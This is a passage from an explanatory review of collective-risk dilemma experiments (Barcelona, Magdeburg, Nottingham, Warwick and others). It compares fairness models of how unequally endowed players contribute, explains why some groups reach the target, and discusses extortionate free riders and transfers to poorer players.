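*w* × (the equal-share contribution) + (1 − *w*) × (the equal-amount contribution),

where *w* is the weight on equal shares, between 0 and 1. As a share of the endowment, the equal-share part is the same for everyone, while the equal-amount part is larger for the poor. The share therefore falls as the endowment rises, and the amount of money still increases.

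This formula fits the Barcelona averages best with a *w* of about 0.62, and the Warwick averages with a *w* of 0.63. The figures for linear games give a *w* between 0.74 and 0.79 at Gini coefficients up to 0.25. In the successful groups that Waichman and colleagues studied, rich and poor players gave nearly equal shares, so *w* was about 1.

These values describe the gap more than they explain it. When endowments are not too far apart, *w* nearly equals the elasticity, and the formula does not show why *w* should be 0.6 in one experiment and 1 in another.

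### Applying the models to a collective-risk dilemma

The next table compares the shares given in Barcelona with three predictions. The equal-payoff column shows what players would give if they all wanted to finish with the same sum. The matching model predicts that the share falls in a straight line, so the matching column uses the straight line closest to the averages. The last column uses the mixture of two rules with a *w* of 0.62. The equal-payoff and mixture columns assume that the group raises the €131 it actually raised, and the equal-payoff column ignores the €40 cap.

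| Endowment | Share given | Equal payoffs | Matching | Mixture of two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 71% | 9% | 70% | 75% |
| €30 | 67% | 40% | 64% | 62% |
| €40 | 54% | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| €50 | 53% | 64% | 51% | 51% |
| €60 | 47% | 70% | 45% | 48% |

The prediction of equal payoffs is clearly wrong. The other two columns are about equally close, and there are too few players at each endowment to tell from the averages which is better.

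The matching model fits only if the players had very inaccurate expectations. In that model, everyone gives a smaller share than they expect from others, except that someone with almost no endowment would give exactly the expected share. Extending the straight line back to an endowment of zero puts the expected share at about 82 per cent, whatever the values of α and γ. The average share across the six players was actually 57 per cent, and they could see each other's payments after every round. The model can explain why rich players hold back, but not why poor players would pay a larger share than they see others paying.

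The mixture of the two rules does better. It predicts that the poor will give a larger share than members of equal groups and that the rich will give a smaller one. It also predicts that players with the average endowment of €40 will give the same in equal and unequal groups, as they did. It cannot explain the 12 "hyper-generous" players with €20 or €30, who at one stage were paying faster than either rule required.

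Reciprocity is another reason to doubt that the matching model applies to threshold games. In linear games, Wang and colleagues found that players gave more after their partner had given more, and simulations without reciprocity could not reproduce the high contributions they observed. In their threshold games, the link between a partner's earlier giving and a player's own was weak or negative, since a generous partner leaves less to contribute toward the threshold.

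In a linear game, every unit paid returns α, but in a collective-risk dilemma a payment matters mainly if it decides whether the group reaches the target. In the last round, almost any player would cover a small shortfall if nobody else would, even if the division seemed very unfair.

Ideas of fairness probably matter more in the early rounds, when players are settling on one of many workable divisions. Riedl reports a coordination experiment in which equilibria that matched an idea of fairness were the most stable, in both equal and unequal groups. Wang and colleagues concluded from their 2023 threshold game that people favour the equilibrium in which everyone gives the same proportion.

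The mixture model is the easiest of the three to apply to collective-risk games, because it needs neither reciprocity nor a steady return on each payment. A fuller model would also include the money players stand to lose. It would still have to explain why the poor accept a division that leaves them with so little. Self-interest is part of the answer, since even the poorest Barcelona players did better on average than they would have if nobody had paid.

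### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Researchers could have players commit in advance to a response to each possible contribution by a partner. Suppose a player has €60 and the partner gives €10 out of €20. The €60 player would give €10 to match the amount, €30 to match the share, or €50 to leave both with €10. Someone who always chose €20 would be compromising between matching the amount and matching the share. The average could also be €20 without anyone compromising, if half of the players chose €10 and half chose €30.

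The models described here assume that richer and poorer players have the same preferences, but in the experiment by Hariskos and colleagues, the rich tended to match amounts and the poor tended to match shares. Experiments should therefore have each participant decide in both roles. If the same people changed rules when they changed roles, a single set of weights would describe them wrongly, even if it fitted the averages.

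Experimenters could also pay players for accurately predicting what the others will give. In the matching model, a player who expects 10 points less from others gives 10 points less, whether rich or poor. Asking for predictions before every round would show whether inequality lowers expectations from the start, and whether rich and poor players come to expect different things as the gap widens.

Multiplying every endowment, payment and target by ten would test whether the absolute amount of money matters. The matching model with a fixed γ predicts a wider gap between the shares that rich and poor players give, because the same share would cost the rich much more. The simple mixture of two rules and the model of envy and guilt both predict no change.

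None of these tests would show how much of the poor players' giving in a collective-risk dilemma comes from the fear of losing everything. Researchers could find out by grouping each participant with computer players and announcing what the computers will contribute. In some groups the computers would reach the target alone, and in others the participant would have to pay the last few euros. Participants who paid only when the target depended on them would be protecting their money. Payments in groups already certain to succeed would need another explanation, such as participants' sense of what they ought to give.

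## Why some unequal groups reach the target and others do not

Every unequal group in Barcelona reached its target, while in Magdeburg only two of the ten unequal groups without pledges did. The Barcelona players had a much wider margin, but student groups with the same margin have often failed.

### How the Barcelona groups got ahead

A group needs to average €12 a round to raise €120. Supplementary figures from Vicens and colleagues imply that the Barcelona groups paid about €16 a round until the fund held €30, €15 a round until it held €96, and €9 a round after that. At this pace, a group has about €90 after six rounds, which is €18 ahead of schedule. It then needs only €7.50 a round, which two players can supply by paying €4 each. The early payments therefore protected groups against members who later stopped paying.

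Groups reached the €120 target after 8.8 rounds on average, and most players then stopped paying, but the fund still ended about €11 over the target, at about €131. Six people who choose at the same time will often overshoot slightly, but the successful groups that Waichman and colleagues studied exceeded the same target by only €3 to €5.

The original student groups of 2008 had the same endowments, target and chance of loss as the equal groups in Barcelona, yet five of the ten failed. *Combating climate change* (Cloos and Greiff, 2021) reports that almost all of these students paid €2 in the first round and that their groups raised an average of €118.20. The failing groups must have come close to the target, since they averaged about €111 even if the successful groups overshot it by €5 each.

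The average Barcelona group paid only 11 per cent more than the average student group. When groups finish so near the target, a small increase in giving can enable many more of them to reach it.

A more recent student experiment went much like the original. In 2023, Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti gave 540 students at the University of Nottingham £40 each for *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. Thirty of their 90 groups played by essentially the original rules, with a target of £120 and a 90 per cent chance of loss. These groups paid less than £12 a round until round 8, and apparently nine of the 30 missed the target.

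Fourteen of these 40 student groups failed, compared with none of the 24 equal groups in Barcelona. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 1,000.

### What 26 successes can show

All 26 unequal Barcelona groups reached the target, but this does not prove that groups like them always succeed. If their true success rate were 87 per cent, with about one group in eight failing in the long run, all 26 would still succeed about 3 per cent of the time. A much lower rate is hard to reconcile with the result.

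The experiment also can't show whether inequality makes success less likely. If inequality caused one group in 20 to fail, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all 26 groups succeeded. And the game was easy for equal groups, so inequality may have caused no failures here even if it would cause many in a harder game.

### A wide margin is not enough

The table compares Barcelona with five other experiments. In all of them, the group had to raise half of its original money.

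| Experiment | Chance of loss | Margin | What players saw | Inequality | Successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2008) | 90% | €96 | Each payment | None | 5 of 10 |
| Nottingham, control groups | 90% | £96 | Each payment, but no running total | None | About 21 of 30 |
| Barcelona | 90% | €96 | Each payment and running totals | None | 24 of 24 |
| Barcelona | 90% | €96 | Each payment and running totals | Endowments | 26 of 26 |
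| Magdeburg, no pledges | 50% | €18 | Each payment and running totals | None | 5 of 10 |
| Magdeburg, no pledges | 50% | €18 | Each payment and running totals | Forced payments | 2 of 10 |
| Waichman and colleagues | 67%, of losing 75% | €0 | Each payment and running totals | None | 8 of 21 |
| Waichman and colleagues | 67%, of losing 75% | €0 | Each payment and running totals | Endowments | 12 of 21 |
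| Waichman and colleagues | 67%, of losing 60% or 90% | €0 | Each payment and running totals | Size of loss | 14 of 21 |
| Waichman and colleagues | 67%, of losing 60% or 90% | −€4.80 | Each payment and running totals | Endowments and size of loss | 13 of 22 |
| Warwick | 50% | £0 | Group total only | Endowments | 48 of 60 |

The first four rows have the same margin and the same chance of loss, but the share of groups that reached the target ranges from half to all. Warwick groups had no margin, yet they reached the target more often than either set of student groups with a margin of 96.

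Waichman and colleagues designed their experiment so that reaching the target would not raise a group's average earnings. Members of successful groups finished with about €19.40 each, slightly less than the €20 they could have expected if nobody had paid, but they avoided the risk of losing most of their money. More than half of the groups succeeded, so people will often pay to remove a risk even when doing so does not raise their average earnings.

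The 2008 experiment showed that the margin matters when everything else stays the same, but the margin does not explain why success rates differ between experiments.

### Participants, feedback and the climate

Vicens and colleagues varied only the endowments and the menu of payments. Every version succeeded completely, so neither can be the reason.

A more likely explanation is a difference in who played. These players were festival visitors, while the groups that failed elsewhere were mostly university students. Vicens and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender on contributions, and groups that included children gave about as much as groups of adults. In the equal groups, less educated people contributed more, which might suggest that students would give less, but to test this, researchers would need to have students and members of the public play the same version of the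 game.

Optimism does not seem to explain why the Barcelona groups reached the target. Only about 35 per cent of players expected to reach it, and they did not give significantly more than the others. Mokos (2024) found a stronger link in another threshold game about the climate, where participants who thought the goal was achievable and wanted to reach it contributed more. However, they were surveyed after the game, so those whose group had done well had good reason to call the goal achievable.

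No experiment in the table changed only the feedback, so its effect is unknown. The detailed feedback in Barcelona may have helped groups stay on schedule, but players in Magdeburg saw much the same information and often failed. Warwick players saw only the group's total and succeeded more often.

Knowledge about climate change is the easiest explanation to rule out, because 91 per cent of the Barcelona players failed the questions about it. Concern about climate change is harder to rule out. The festival took place the week after the Paris climate summit, and successful groups knew that their money would plant trees in a nearby park. Mokos found that people were more likely to cooperate if they thought their own actions were important and effective against climate change. But the Nottingham students were also paying for trees, and almost a third of their control groups failed. To measure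 the effect of paying for trees, researchers would have to offer some groups trees and others a less appealing cause.

The Barcelona groups succeeded by paying early, but it is not clear why they paid so early. Early giving does seem to predict success more generally. Waichman and colleagues found that, in all four versions of their game, groups with higher first-round payments were more likely to succeed. In the Nottingham control groups, the correlation between a player's first payment and total payment was about 0.6, so players who started generously tended to continue.

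Self-interest does not obviously favour contributing early. In the simulations of *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, players copied whatever had earned others the most. They learned to wait when the only possible loss came at a known time and the risk dropped sharply at a threshold. The Barcelona players faced almost the same situation but contributed early.

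### Whether inequality makes coordination harder

In results that Waichman and colleagues published in 2021, equal groups had the lowest success rate, at 38 per cent, while groups with both unequal endowments and unequal losses succeeded 59 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected equal groups to do best, because they have one obvious fair division, and groups unequal in both respects to do worst, because selfish, risk-neutral players in them would pay nothing. They presented the results as a challenge to the common belief that differences between players hinder cooperation.

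This is good evidence that inequality does not always do serious harm, but weak evidence that it helps. Of the six possible comparisons between the four versions, only the one between equal groups and those with unequal losses came near the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). For unequal endowments alone, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 11 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 49.

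The Magdeburg results show the opposite effect. Without pledges, the success rate was 30 percentage points lower in unequal groups than in equal ones. Both experiments were small, so even this disagreement between them may be due to chance. If inequality had the same true effect in both, the estimates would be this far apart about one time in 20.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Burton-Chellew and his colleagues found that unequal groups succeeded less often, while Brown and Kroll did not. Cloos and Greiff used a longer version of the Magdeburg method, in which a computer decided the first 10 of 20 rounds and left some players with more money than others. Equal groups reached the target somewhat more often than unequal ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their players also had less to lose, because they kept any money they had not contributed and could lose only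 part of a separate sum.

In the experiment by Waichman and colleagues, equal groups that could still reach the target before the last round were more likely to fail than unequal groups in the same position. Thirteen of the 21 equal groups could still reach it, and five of those failed. Of the 64 unequal groups, 43 could still reach it, and four of those failed. The money already in the fund perfectly predicted which unequal groups would succeed, but it did not do so for equal groups, some of which failed with a sum that could have been enough.

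Waichman and colleagues suggest that people are more forgiving of low contributions when the fair division is unclear. In an equal group, everyone knows that each player should give €20, so a player who has given €14 is plainly free riding. The others may refuse to cover the missing €6 even though doing so would save their own money. In an unequal group, a player who gives less than expected might have a different idea of fairness, so the others may be more willing to make up the difference.

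A last-round difference this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 40. But the researchers had not predicted it, and they did not ask players why they paid or refused. They could test the idea by adding a computer player that always falls €6 short, then comparing how much people add in equal and unequal groups.

Contributions from the better-placed players seem to have mattered most. In each unequal version, players with more money or less to lose paid more in the first round in groups that succeeded than in groups that failed, while the others paid about the same in both. When endowments differed, players also gave more in later rounds if the richer members had so far carried more of the burden. This resembles Magdeburg, where early payments by the rich distinguished successful groups from failing ones, although generous people may simply have ended up in the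 same groups.

### Players who leave others to make up the shortfall

The Nottingham experiment complicates the idea that groups with equal endowments do not forgive low contributions. Its players all had £40 and an obvious fair share of £20, yet most groups made up the difference when some members paid less.

Milinski and Innocenti called anyone who gave at least £20 a "fair player" and anyone who gave less an "extortioner". The term "extortioner" comes from game theory, where an extortionate strategy gets a player more than the others but still leaves them better off if they cooperate. The players could not talk to or threaten each other, but someone who kept giving too little left the rest to choose between covering the shortfall and probably losing everything.

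Fair players gave more in groups with more extortioners. In the two versions with additional losses during the game, between 54 and 58 per cent of fair players gave more than £20. One control group with four extortioners still reached the target because one of the other two members gave £28 and the other gave £40, keeping nothing from the game.

The higher risk may explain why these equal groups were more forgiving than those that Waichman and colleagues studied. Suppose a player has £20 left and the group needs another £6. In Nottingham, with a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, paying the £6 leaves the player with £14 instead of an expected £2, so refusing to help a free rider costs £12 on average. Under Waichman and colleagues' rules, a player with €20 who pays €6 keeps €14 instead of an expected €10, so refusing costs an average of €4.

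Players can make up for only so many others who give nothing. In Nottingham, each player's self-interest limit was £36, because a player could expect to keep £4 of their £40 if nobody paid. If two players gave nothing, the other four had to pay £30 each to reach the target, which still left them £10 each. If three gave nothing, the other three had to pay their entire £40, which no selfish player would agree to at the start.

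Unequal groups can make up for some free riders more easily than others. In Barcelona, if the two poorest players gave nothing, the other four could raise up to €152 within their limits and the €4 cap. If the two richest gave nothing, the rest could raise only €117 and would miss the target. If only one player gave nothing, the others could still reach the target, whichever player it was.

Groups in Magdeburg still needed €84 when free play began. If one poor player contributed nothing, the others, if selfish and risk-neutral, would be willing to pay up to €88 in total. If one rich player contributed nothing, they would pay only up to €82, which is too little. A group could therefore depend on every rich player's contribution, even though its margin was the same as an equal group's. This could help explain why rich players' payments differed so much between successful and failing groups.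 In Warwick, where there was no margin, selfish and risk-neutral players would miss the target if even one player, rich or poor, contributed nothing.

Some players in the Barcelona groups also held back. The clustering put 39 per cent of players in the equal groups into the "greedy" cluster, close to the 36 per cent of Nottingham control players who counted as extortioners, though the labels come from different methods and the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the greedy players in Barcelona began by paying about €2 a round, their fair share, and cut back only later. Only one of the 320 players gave nothing before the group reached its target. Barcelona may have succeeded partly because its least generous players still gave a good deal.

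The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes extortioners as a fixed type of person who makes up around 40 per cent of participants in this and other studies. In the Nottingham data, the figure is 190 out of 540, or 35 per cent. The correlation between first payments and totals is also 0.6 or less, low enough that many people could have changed their behaviour during the game. Each person played only one game, so the experiment cannot show whether the same people would hold back in another group.

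The link between the number of extortioners and failure is partly arithmetic, because anyone who pays less than £20 counts as an extortioner. Members of a failing group paid less than £20 on average, so the group must have at least one extortioner and will usually have several. Even a group that raises exactly £120 has at least one unless everyone paid exactly £20. A player who gave £18 and stopped because the group was about to succeed is counted the same way as one who gave nothing.

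### Paying poorer players to contribute

If a group is short of money and its richer members are contributing little, one remedy is to let them pay the poorer members to contribute. These payments do not by themselves lower the cost of reaching the target, but they can if some players achieve more than others with the same amount of money.

Researchers usually build this into the game by giving players different costs of contributing. In climate policy, the cost of cutting emissions by one more unit, called the marginal abatement cost, is often higher in rich countries, which may have already made the cheapest cuts. Suppose a rich player must spend €3 to add €1 to the fund, while a poor player spends only €1. The fund grows by €2 if the rich player spends €6 directly, but by €6 if the rich player gives that money to a poor player who contributes it.

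Greiff and Kempa (2023), in *Avoiding Catastrophic Climate Change*, tested transfers in a collective-risk dilemma with these differences in wealth and cost. Almost 1,000 people played in groups of four and faced a 90 per cent chance of losing everything if they missed the target. In the main version, the rich players could vote on whether to transfer some of their money to the poor. Kempa (2025) reports in *It’s not just Charity* that this raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

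Rich players contributed less and poor players more, and the total cost of reaching the target fell. Both types of player earned more on average, even though the rich had paid for the transfers. If missing the target carries a 90 per cent chance of loss, raising the success rate by 20 percentage points increases what a player can expect to keep by roughly 18 per cent of the money they have left. A rich player gains if the transfer costs less than that, even before counting the saving from lower contributions.

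Greiff and Kempa used further versions of the game to rule out two other explanations: that poor players were simply returning a favour, and that the result depended on generous groups choosing to make transfers. Transfers unrelated to the climate may have helped groups succeed about as well, but they were less cost-efficient.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions*, found an even larger effect with a different kind of payment. Each group of six students had one rich player and five poor ones, and the rich player began with as much money as the other five together. Each unit contributed cost the rich player two or three times as much as it cost a poor player. In half of the groups, the rich player could also pay into a reward fund each round, which the poor players shared in proportion to their contributions.

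The target was reached by 42 of 60 groups with rewards, compared with 13 of 60 without them. The chance of loss was 50 per cent in most groups and 70 per cent for some or all players in the others. The table shows the average share of their endowments that players spent, calculated from the six versions of each game.

| Game | Poor players: contributions | Rich player: contributions | Rich player: rewards |
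|---|---|---|---|
| Without rewards | 36% | 56% | – |
| With rewards | 65% | 8% | 57% |

Without rewards, rich players gave a larger share of their endowment than poor players did, by about 20 percentage points. This reversed the usual gap, although contributing cost the rich more. Each group had only one rich player, who may have known that the group could hardly succeed without them.

With rewards, the contribution gap reversed and grew to about 56 percentage points, and the poor players now gave the larger share of their endowments. But the rich player gave away 57 per cent of their endowment in rewards. Because the rich player had as much money as the five poor players together, this gave each poor player an average of 57 per cent of their own endowment. Counting rewards, the poor players spent only about 7 per cent of their endowments, while the rich player spent about 66 per cent.

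The poor players could not contribute the rewards they received, so the rewards did not work by giving them more to spend. Dong and colleagues found that the poor contributed more in groups where the rich player paid larger rewards (correlation 0.80). Part of this correlation may arise because a rich player has more reason to keep paying rewards when the poor are contributing well.

Neither experiment shows how well transfers would work in the Barcelona, Warwick or Magdeburg games. In those games, every player's euro or pound added the same amount to the fund, so a transfer could not reduce the total amount needed to reach the target. A reward for contributing could still help, because a rich player could use it to compensate a poor one for giving more than half of a small endowment.
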